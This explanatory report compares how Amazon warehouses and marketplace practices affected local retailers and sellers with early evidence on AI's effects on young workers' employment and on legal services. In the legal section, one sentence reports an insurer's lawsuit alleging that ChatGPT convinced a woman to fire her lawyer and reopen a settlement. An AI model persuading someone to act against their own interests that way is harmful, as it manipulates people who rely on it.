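After a warehouse opened, the incomes of retail workers in the same county fell by an average of 2.4 percent. Hourly workers bore most of the loss, with incomes falling 2.5 percent, or $825 a year, and 4.2 percent after two years, while salaried staff lost little. In a stricter test, Chava and colleagues compared workers at the same company in different counties and accounted for regional changes over time. They found a smaller loss for hourly workers of 1.4 percent, or about $460 a year.

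Workers earned less almost entirely because their hours fell by 1.2 percent, or about 24 minutes a week. Their hourly rate did not change. Shops probably sold less and needed less work done. Monopsony power seems a less likely cause because it would have lowered the hourly rate.

The youngest and oldest workers lost the most. Incomes fell 2.1 percent for workers under 25, 1 percent for those aged 25 to 34, and 3.6 percent for those over 64. The newest employees lost 3.3 percent and the longest-serving 1.1 percent. Part-time workers lost about 2.5 percent and full-time workers 1 percent. Chava and colleagues suggest that age may reflect how productive workers are and how much they know about their company. This could explain the young workers' losses, but it's less obvious why those over 64 lost the most.

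People who lost their jobs drop out of the payroll records, so the income figures exclude the largest losses. The records also cover only one employer per person, so someone who made up the missing hours elsewhere would look worse off than they were.

Chava and colleagues tested the second possibility with credit records. Among hourly workers who already relied heavily on credit cards, the share at least 90 days behind on payments rose by 0.6 percentage points in counties with a new warehouse. This suggests that some of them could not replace the lost income. But the share did not rise in surrounding counties, where incomes had fallen by almost as much.

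### Sales and closures at nearby shops

After an Amazon warehouse opened in a county, sales at the average shop there fell by about 4 percent, and the number of employees fell by 2.1 percent, or 36 jobs per 100 shops. When Chava and colleagues added similar shops in counties without a warehouse to the comparison, the fall in sales was 2.4 to 2.7 percent. Restaurants' sales did not change, so a general slump in local spending probably doesn't explain the result.

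A warehouse also raised the share of shops that closed by about 3 percentage points, from 13.6 percent in a normal year. The increase was 3.8 points for the youngest third of shops and 1.7 points for the oldest third. It was also larger for small shops than for large ones, whereas the losses near new Walmarts depended more on what a shop sold. The rate at which small shops opened fell by 8.1 percent in counties within 100 miles of a warehouse.

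Income losses still varied with what a shop sold. Hourly workers' incomes fell by 3.5 percent in home improvement stores and 2.2 percent in general merchandise stores, compared with 1.4 percent for all hourly retail workers in the same kind of test. Chava and colleagues think Amazon has a bigger advantage where customers gain little from seeing goods in person. If so, a profession's exposure to AI may depend partly on how much its clients value meeting a professional in person.

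### Where the jobs went

An earlier version of the research, *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2022), estimated that a county with a new warehouse lost 938 retail jobs per quarter but gained 256 jobs in transport and warehousing and 143 in restaurants. Adding these up gives a net loss of 539 jobs per quarter, so the gains offset about 43 percent of the retail losses.

The figure of 938 comes from multiplying a 2.9-point fall in retail job growth by the 32,373 retail jobs in the average county with a warehouse. Taken literally, losing that many jobs every quarter would total about 15,000 after four years, or 46 percent of the county's retail jobs. That is hard to believe when the average shop cut its staff by only 2.1 percent.

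The version published in 2023 dropped these job figures. It estimated the effect on the number of jobs instead of on job growth, using four versions of the data. The table converts the published percentages into jobs the same way, using the average number of jobs in counties with a warehouse.

| Type of work | 2022 version, jobs per quarter | 2023 version, total change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −938 | −190 to −830 |
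| Transport and warehousing | +256 | +1,760 to +2,370 |
| Restaurants and hotels | +143 | −200 to −1,180 |
| All three | −539 | −250 to +1,980 |

The later estimates change the conclusion. In three of the four versions, the county with the warehouse gained more jobs in these industries than it lost. The retail loss is also uncertain. It is statistically significant in only one version, and then only at the 10 percent level. (All these changes are relative to other industries in the same county, so they don't give the change in total employment.)

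In surrounding counties, where the nearest warehouse was in another county within 100 miles, retail jobs fell by about 1.1 percent in the two largest versions of the data, and transport and warehousing jobs did not rise. As a rough illustration, if 40 such counties each had the national average of 4,664 retail jobs and lost 1.1 percent of them, they would lose about 2,050 jobs in total, about as many as the county with the warehouse would gain in transport and warehousing.

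The new jobs also differed from the ones lost. Using data on metropolitan areas, Chava and colleagues found fewer retail salespeople and general managers, and more stock clerks, packers, bookkeeping clerks and delivery drivers. A cashier who lost hours might not want one of these jobs, or might live too far away to take it.

### What a warehouse opening measures

People could buy from Amazon before it built a warehouse nearby. A new warehouse mainly makes delivery faster, so these estimates measure the effect of faster delivery rather than of online shopping as a whole. If online shopping cut local shops' sales by 10 percent everywhere, and a nearby warehouse cut them by another 4 percent, a comparison of counties with and without a nearby warehouse would find only the 4 percent, because the 10 percent loss occurs in both.

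The effect of distance supports this interpretation. Hourly workers' incomes fell by 1.8 percent in counties up to 50 miles from a warehouse and by 2.2 percent in counties 50 to 100 miles away. Beyond 100 miles there was almost no effect. If shops had suffered mainly because the warehouse hired away their staff, the effect should have been strongest close by, since few people commute more than 50 miles. Shops more than 100 miles away may still have lost business to Amazon.

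Like Walmart, Amazon chose its sites, favoring counties with high retail sales, high incomes and growing population density. This choice could hide some of the harm to shops. But if residents of those counties were already moving to online shopping faster than people elsewhere, the estimates overstate the harm.

Several checks make it less likely that the estimated losses are overstated. Shops' sales had not been falling before the warehouses opened, and local searches for eBay, a rival website without warehouses, did not rise afterwards. The estimated losses were larger when the researchers used an instrumental variable that combined distance to postal facilities with the generosity of state subsidies. But the researchers had no local figures for Amazon's sales, so they relied on Google searches for Prime. These were 20 percent higher within a year of an opening than four years before it,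 but they don't measure purchases.

### When Amazon sells its sellers' products

Amazon also hosts independent sellers, who list goods on its website and pay it a share of each sale. By 2013 it had more than two million of them, and they accounted for about 40 percent of its sales. They depend on Amazon for customers, much as legal software firms that build on AI models depend on the suppliers of those models.

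Amazon can see which of these products sell well and start selling them itself. Suppose a seller buys a lamp for $60, sells it for $100 and pays Amazon a 15 percent fee. Amazon earns $15 per lamp without buying any stock. If it could buy and sell the lamp at the same prices, it would earn $40, or $25 more. If finding a supplier and managing the stock cost $5,000 a year, Amazon would gain by selling the lamp itself only if it sold more than 200 a year. It would therefore have a reason to sell popular products itself and leave slow-selling ones to marketplace sellers.

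In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Zhu and Liu tested whether Amazon behaves this way. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered, in categories such as toys, electronics and sports equipment. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. Amazon sold the same products rather than copies under its own brand.

Amazon tended to choose products with more sales, higher prices and better reviews. The odds of Amazon choosing a product were 25 percent higher if its average rating was above four stars than if it had no ratings. Amazon was less likely to choose products whose sellers answered many customer questions, probably because it would have had to take over that work. If AI companies make similar choices, firms that build on their models will be safer when their products require a lot of specialist support.

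Amazon might have found the same popular products independently, so the pattern doesn't prove that it used its sellers' data. Zhu and Liu consider independent discovery unlikely because Amazon was somewhat less likely to choose products it already stored and shipped for sellers. They would not expect that difference if Amazon ignored information about its sellers.

To measure the effects, the researchers matched each product Amazon had started selling with a similar one that it had not. Prices were about the same in the two groups, and customer ratings were no higher for the products Amazon sold. Shipping cost customers $1.84 less on average when Amazon was the seller, and those products sold better. Part of the increase in sales may have come from Amazon displaying its own offers more prominently.

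The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product if Amazon had started selling it. Compared with other sellers, those who faced competition from Amazon reduced the total number of products they listed by 24 percent, although Amazon had typically started selling only one or two of their products. They also became slightly less likely to use Amazon's storage and delivery service.

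The response seems large for the loss of one or two products, even popular ones. Zhu and Liu think that competing with Amazon taught sellers that the threat was real and discouraged them from expanding there. But they observed each seller only twice, so they could not check whether the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. A shorter list of products doesn't show how much revenue a seller lost or whether it moved its business to another website.

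*Friends or foes?*, Zhu's later survey of similar studies, found that platform owners have motives besides capturing profit, and that their effects on the firms they compete with vary. Intel, for example, generally avoided competing with companies that built devices around its processors. Those companies had to invest heavily in working with Intel's technology, and might not have done so if they had expected Intel to take their market.

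### Seller fees and the antitrust case

Amazon can also take more of its sellers' income by raising fees, without selling anything itself. In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and 17 states sued the company for allegedly illegally maintaining a monopoly. The complaint, FTC (2023), says that Amazon takes close to half of every dollar from the typical seller that uses its storage and delivery service. It quotes one seller as saying "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it".

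In *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, published in August, Knox (2026) put Amazon's seller fees at around half of sellers' revenue, citing research by Knox's own organization and others. Knox, a critic of Amazon, also reports that the company now holds back sellers' earnings for days or weeks longer than it used to. Some of the fees cover storage and delivery, which a seller that left would have to pay someone else for, so not all of that half is the price of reaching Amazon's customers.

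How much Amazon can charge sellers depends on whether they have alternatives. According to the FTC's complaint, as summarized by Reuters, Amazon had 77 percent of the "online superstore" market in 2021 and Walmart had 13 percent. Those shares depend on how the FTC defines the market. Amazon's share of all American retail was far smaller, since online sales made up only 13.3 percent of retail that year.

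The FTC also argues that Amazon's rules raise prices on other websites. It claims that until 2019 Amazon's contracts banned sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has also been able to remove a seller's offer from the "Buy Box", the button most customers use to order, if it finds the product cheaper on another site.

Such a rule could cause Amazon's fees to raise prices on other sites. Suppose a seller needs to keep $40 from each sale. If Amazon takes half the price, the seller has to charge $80 there. On its own website, where selling and shipping take only 20 percent, it could charge $50. But if it did, it would lose the Buy Box, and with it most of its sales on Amazon. It therefore charges $80 on both sites, and people who buy from its website pay $30 more, even if they never use Amazon.

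The FTC and the states say the rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says they protect customers' trust. No one has yet tested either claim at trial. Rhodes gives a trial date of March 29, 2027, before a judge without a jury. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to postpone it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. In a separate case, California alleges that Amazon influenced prices at Walmart, Target and other retailers. A judge refused to order an immediate halt because the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing, Law360 reported in *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*.

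Sellers also pay Amazon for advertising on its website. On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed another lawsuit, which accuses Amazon of misleading 1.2 million advertisers about how it set prices in its advertising auctions. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion. *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon over inflated advertising prices* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Amazon called the accusation of a companywide effort to deceive "patently false".

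## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

ChatGPT became available across the United States at once, in November 2022, so studies of AI and jobs compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that use AI with firms that don't. The largest differences so far are among workers in their twenties, and researchers disagree about how much of these differences AI caused.

### How an exposure score works

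*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) introduced a widely used score of how exposed each occupation is to AI. It rates the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a government database. A task gets one point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, half a point if that would require extra software built on the model, and zero otherwise. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

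Suppose a lawyer's job consisted of ten equally important tasks. A model alone could speed up two of them, such as drafting letters and summarizing documents, and these count as one point each. It could speed up another four, such as searching case law, only with software connected to a legal database, so these count as half a point each. The last four, including appearing in court and negotiating, score zero. The job's score is (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4.

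The score doesn't mean AI will replace 40 percent of lawyers, because it leaves out whether firms have bought the software, whether the law allows them to use it, and whether cheaper work would attract more clients. It also reflects what language models could do in 2023, when GPT-4 rated the tasks. Lawyers ranked fairly low for an occupation that people can do from home. If later models have improved more at legal work than at other work, the ranking is out of date.

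### The 19 percent gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most prominent study using these scores. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by exposure, divides them into five groups and tracks employment by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

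If each set of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed set would now have 890 and the other 1,100. The exposed set would therefore be 19 percent smaller, which is the study's headline result. Of the 210-job difference, 110 are jobs the exposed set lost and 100 are growth it did not have. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19 percent is the effect of AI only if young people's employment would otherwise have grown equally fast in both sets of occupations and AI did not affect the less exposed ones. The second condition is doubtful because a graduate who can't find an exposed job may take another kind. Suppose 570 young people work in exposed jobs and 430 in other jobs, roughly the proportions in the ADP data. If AI diverts 50 newcomers from the first set to the second, the numbers become 520 and 480. Nobody is out of work and exposed jobs have lost 9 percent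 of their young workers, but the method would give a gap of 18 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. Their best evidence that AI played a part is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do tasks for them, but not in those where Claude mostly helped them do the tasks. The usage data come from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude.

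The ADP sample includes few firms with fewer than ten workers, so it misses most small practices, and it overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

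The two sources match much more closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Part of that difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The evidence of a gap is therefore stronger for the sector that includes law firms than for the one that includes hospitals.

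### Changes since the 2025 versions

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* reports that the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent about a year later, with both figures measured the same way. Earlier versions of the study reported relative declines of 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures are not directly comparable because they adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, and the new ones do not.

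The adjusted estimates have become less certain. About 30 percent of the records lack a job title, and the researchers now fill in many of the missing titles from the worker's other records. They also improved how they match occupations to exposure scores. With these changes and the August 2025 rules for including firms, the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth drops from 11 to 5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. In the next most exposed fifth, it rises from 10 to 12 percent and remains significant.

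The adjusted estimates compare occupations within the same firm, so they can rule out the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for companies that were cutting all kinds of staff. The data are still evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence than they were in 2025.

### Hiring and headcount in France

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar gap in hiring in France. They combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations included translators, journalists and people who prepare economic or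 financial studies. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap was smaller among older workers.

The number of permanent contracts that ended among the same young workers also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. If an exposed employer with 100 young workers used to hire 30 a year and lose 30, it would now hire about 22 and lose about 23, so a large fall in hiring would reduce its young staff by only one or two a year. The two changes also affect each other, because people are less likely to quit when few other employers are hiring, and a firm that loses fewer people has fewer to replace.

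Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. This makes large overall job losses at those firms unlikely, but it doesn't contradict the American result. In the ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs made up less than 6 percent of all workers in 2022. If that group were 19 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, total employment would be only about 1 percent lower, which a comparison of firms could easily miss.

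Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, studied people who actually used AI. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including legal professionals and journalists, and linked the answers to official employment records. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. This is good evidence against a large early effect on people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about newcomers or the more capable AI systems firms have used since the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

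### Where youth hiring fell anyway

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette lists other possible causes of recent trends, including adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

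The Canadian result is evidence that AI did not cause the whole decline, but a general slump can make a smaller effect in exposed jobs hard to see. France seems to have had both. If the 7.5 percent fall in the least exposed occupations measures the general slump, the slump accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the most exposed ones. In Sweden too, a weak economy was the main cause of the overall drop in job advertisements, while young people fared worse than older workers in AI-related fields, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026).

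The evidence from Norway is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. In 2025, 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, compared with an EU average of 15 percent. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. If use of AI were enough to reduce entry-level hiring, Norway should have been among the first places where that hiring fell.

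### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, call the AI explanation of the American data "flawed". One of the main alternatives is higher American interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The columns cover firms that stayed in the data from 2018 or from 2021.

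| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes little, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

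Another possibility is that companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. Excluding technology companies, the most obvious candidates, narrows the gap only slightly, and excluding computer occupations hardly changes it, but over-hiring elsewhere remains possible. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. By November 2022 they had lost that advantage, and they have since fallen about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. A return to normal would explain only the decline up to November 2022.

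Firms may also have sent entry-level work abroad, which is easiest for work that people can do remotely. But the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so outsourcing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still account for some losses in other office jobs. Remote work might also reduce the hiring of juniors by making them harder to train. Using online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite when they tried to repeat that analysis with payroll records.

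Education is the most serious difficulty, because adjusting for it cuts the gap by at least half. No estimate that includes all three adjustments is statistically significant. The pandemic may have harmed the schooling of recent graduates, making employers less willing to hire them. But education could also be the reason AI affects these jobs, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

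The data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from that of graduates' poor schooling, because in the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent of workers with a degree. This makes the comparison least informative for the professions that AI platforms are entering. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people still did worse if their jobs were more exposed, which poor schooling of graduates can't readily explain. Where more than 70 percent have a degree, as in law and medicine, young workers' employment also fell, but the decline varied much less with exposure.

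### Missing newcomers instead of closed shops

When a big-box store opened near Washington, D.C., the hardest-hit independent shops closed. In the American payroll data, by contrast, the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

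This difference makes sense if AI platforms mostly sell tools to existing firms, which can then keep their clients and hire fewer juniors. But the result is partly built into the data, which follow a fixed set of firms and so leave out any that closed. The gap is similar when the researchers include firms that enter or leave the data, though a firm can also leave by changing its payroll company. Payroll records also omit freelancers, whom studies of online marketplaces cover.

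A firm can shrink its junior staff quickly without dismissing anyone. Suppose it employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, hires 25 new ones at 22 each year, and nobody leaves before turning 26. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it will have 80 young workers after four years. A one-fifth cut in hiring at the end of 2022 would by now have produced a gap close to the one in the ADP data, even if hiring fell no further.

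The example also suggests that if firms don't make up for the missing juniors by hiring experienced people, the gap should move into the 26-to-30 age group as these smaller cohorts get older. That group already shows signs of a gap, of 5 to 7 points before any adjustments, but it is statistically significant only for the firms followed since 2021.

When a firm decides not to hire, nobody records the loss, just as nobody records the shops that never open. The most similar retail study on this point is of supermarkets near new Supercenters, where most of the lost jobs came from stores that stayed open and cut staff or hired less. In the ADP data, base pay changed little with exposure to AI, though the figures exclude bonuses and overtime. This looks similar to the effect of Amazon's warehouses, which reduced shop workers' hours but not their hourly rates.

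### Closer equivalents of a blocked store

Wiltshire could compare counties that got a Supercenter with counties where opponents had stopped one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be firms that tried to adopt it but were stopped by someone else, such as a regulator or a large client worried about confidentiality. Those firms would have wanted AI for the same reasons as the firms that adopted it. Nobody seems to have assembled such a group.

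Studies of firms that adopt AI at different times are a step in that direction. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, according to AI World. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI into the business. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But firms choose when to adopt AI, just as Walmart chose its counties, and a firm that already planned to hire fewer juniors might adopt it sooner. The slowdown also began when ChatGPT was only a few months old, which is another reason for caution.

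A better study would use a large company that gives AI tools to its offices in an order unrelated to their business, for example as their computer contracts come up for renewal. Researchers could then compare hiring at offices that have the tools with hiring at offices that don't have them yet. They would need to start soon, because two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI at the start of 2026, according to a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais.

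National bans would resemble blocked stores more closely, but they would have to last long enough to affect hiring. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which was too short to change how many graduates firms hired that year. During a longer ban, firms would still face foreign competitors that used AI, and some employees would find ways around the ban.

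Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough comparison between American states by grouping them by how much their workers used Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most use, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but the states that use AI most may also have more employers that over-hired during the pandemic.

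## Legal services

In 2026 four large AI companies began selling products for legal work: Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law (which Faisal calls Astra for Legal) in September, and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal in October. Ambrogi (2026) explains in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* that the products are much alike. Each is a general model with added instructions for particular legal tasks and connections to software that lawyers already use.

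Most figures on law firms' revenue, prices and staff date from 2025 or earlier. They reflect general chatbots and tools from specialist companies such as Harvey and Legora, not these four products.

### A contract review from upload to tracked changes

Suppose a company's lawyer receives a draft contract from a supplier. The lawyer opens it in Word and asks Copilot to compare it with the company's playbook, a document that lists the terms the company prefers and the compromises it will accept. The playbook might require the supplier to cover losses of up to a year's fees, while the draft sets the limit at one month's. The model finds the clause and drafts new wording, which Word enters as a tracked change that shows the old and new wording together. The lawyer accepts, rejects or rewrites each edit before sending the contract back.

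In a six-month trial of an earlier version of the tool, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. A Microsoft lawyer said a review that might at first take an hour can often take several minutes. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells the tool, and neither measures whether it missed any problems. But if lawyers reject three edits in ten, a customer who can't tell a good edit from a bad one takes a risk by accepting them all.

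AI does worse on longer tasks. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, cite an October 2026 test in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark for legal agents. (All three work for micro1, a company that publishes other tests of legal AI.)

### Why the products are for lawyers

One reason to sell to lawyers first is that they can catch the model's mistakes. Another is that they already have the material the model needs. A model can't retrieve the terms a firm agreed with a supplier last year unless it can search the firm's files, and it is more likely to cite a nonexistent case if it can't look cases up. OpenAI therefore included an index of American statutes and court decisions in Astra for Law, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law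 firm users* (2026).

Connections to other software supply the rest. OpenAI announced 26 new connections for ChatGPT at the launch. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists some of them, including NetDocuments, which stores firms' documents, and Relativity, which organizes evidence. Firms can keep their existing systems, so the AI product is easier to adopt. Harvey and Legora also connect to these platforms or build on them, so, like Amazon's marketplace sellers, they depend on companies that compete with them.

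Both lawyers and the public can use Anthropic's legal plugins. Hassid (2026), in the newsletter post *Claude for Legal*, writes that the plugins come with an ordinary $20-a-month subscription and that the setup has an option labeled "Non-lawyer".

### Unauthorized practice of law

Selling to lawyers also avoids most of the legal risk. US states ban the unauthorized practice of law, and some treat it as a felony. The term roughly means applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances without a license. A platform could usually explain what an eviction notice is, but it might not be allowed to tell a tenant which defense to use.

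It's unclear how these laws apply to chatbots. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the competing views. Some lawyers think a chatbot that gives legal advice comes close to breaking the law. Others argue that software can't practice law because it isn't a person, or that it only provides information, as a printed guide to court procedure does.

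Companies that offer automated legal help risk lawsuits and new restrictions. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents from customers' answers to simple questions, has faced lawsuits over unauthorized practice since at least 2011. It compensated customers in Missouri and changed its business there. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports on that lawsuit and on a New York bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice.

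### People who go to court without a lawyer

These laws restrict sellers of legal advice, but they don't stop people from representing themselves. For about 20 years, around 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. By fiscal 2025 the share had risen to 16.8 percent (Shah and Levy, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026). Almost all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and hardly appeared in areas such as patents.

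Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts, since prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots. The self-representation rate rose by 6.6 percentage points more in these cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because most prisoners already file without a lawyer, so their rate has little room to rise.

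Other evidence also suggests that AI contributed to the increase in filings, perhaps along with other causes. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a random sample of complaints and found AI-written text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) estimates that AI left clear traces in about 14 percent of the complaints that people wrote without a court form in two large categories of case. Across all categories, people without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it. The additional cases are 35 percent of the later total, well above 14 percent. Either people often use AI in ways that detection misses, such as asking for advice and then writing the complaint themselves, or something else also increased filings.

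For lawyers, it matters whether these people would otherwise have hired one. Zhang and colleagues model the choice between hiring a lawyer, filing alone and doing nothing. As an example, suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60 percent of the time. Someone who files alone wins 30 percent of the time and spends time and effort worth $2,000. If AI halves that effort to $1,000, the best choice depends on the size of the claim as follows:

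| Value of the claim | Best choice before AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $3,333 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| $3,333 to $6,667 | Do nothing | File alone |
| $6,667 to $10,000 | File alone | File alone |
| $10,000 to $13,333 | Hire a lawyer | File alone |
| Over $13,333 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

People in the second row enlarge the market, while those in the fourth row are customers that lawyers lose. In Cohen-Sasson's data, cases filed with a lawyer fell by 3.2 percent, from 31,654 a quarter to 30,637. If the number would otherwise have stayed level and all the missing cases were filed without a lawyer instead, they would account for 45 percent of the new self-represented cases. The true share is probably lower. In civil rights, cases with and without lawyers both increased, and in the other category that Cohen-Sasson examined closely, lawyers were already losing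 cases before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy, using somewhat different data, found that the number of cases with lawyers was essentially flat.

### Who may own a law firm

In most of the US, an AI company can't buy a law firm. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states use as a template for their own, bars nonlawyers from owning or controlling a law firm. Related rules limit who may share in legal fees. The usual justification is that an outside owner might put profit ahead of clients. But the ownership ban also means firms must raise money from their own partners, which makes it harder to build a large business with central billing, marketing and customer service.

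Arizona and Utah have loosened their rules on legal services. Arizona abolished its restrictions on ownership and fee-sharing, and the number of authorized organizations grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah lets organizations apply for exemptions from both the ownership and the unauthorized-practice rules. It received only 20 complaints in total, but its supreme court later tightened the eligibility requirements, and the number of authorized organizations fell from 39 to 11. Researchers could compare prices and employment in Arizona with those in states that kept the restrictions, using those states as a comparison group as Wiltshire used the blocked counties.

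In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 allows non-lawyers to own law firms. These firms need a license as an "alternative business structure", usually from the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The board that oversees legal regulators criticized the authority for failing to act adequately before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023.

In May 2026 Carta, an American company that sells software for managing private investment funds, used this system to buy Avantia, a London law firm with 13 practicing solicitors (The Global Legal Post, *US private capital-focused ERP provider Carta acquires UK ALSP Avantia*). Avantia had held its license since June 2024 and now trades as Carta Law. In *Introducing Carta Law (fka Avantia Law)*, Carta's chief executive, Ward (2026), argues that investment firms shouldn't pay top law firms for large volumes of uncomplicated work.

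Start-ups are following the same route. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, reports that Alecto, a British law firm built around AI, aims to become the country's leading provider of property legal services in 2027. These firms compete with existing practices more directly than sellers of tools do, but they are still very small. Carta Law has 13 solicitors, which is less than 4 percent of the number of staff at a typical Supercenter.

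### Higher profits and more work kept in-house

Large law firms are doing very well, although many of their clients are trying to use them less. *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, compares two industry reports. In one, profits per lawyer at the 100 highest-grossing American firms had risen by nearly 54 percent since 2019. In the other, 65 percent of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and the share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had dropped from 58 to 37 percent.

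The two findings are compatible, because 65 percent is a share of departments rather than of work. Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million a year on outside lawyers, and 65 of them take back 5 percent of that work. Law firms lose $3.25 million, or 3.25 percent of the total, and a 4 percent increase in their rates more than makes up for it. The rise in profits began three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have caused all of it.

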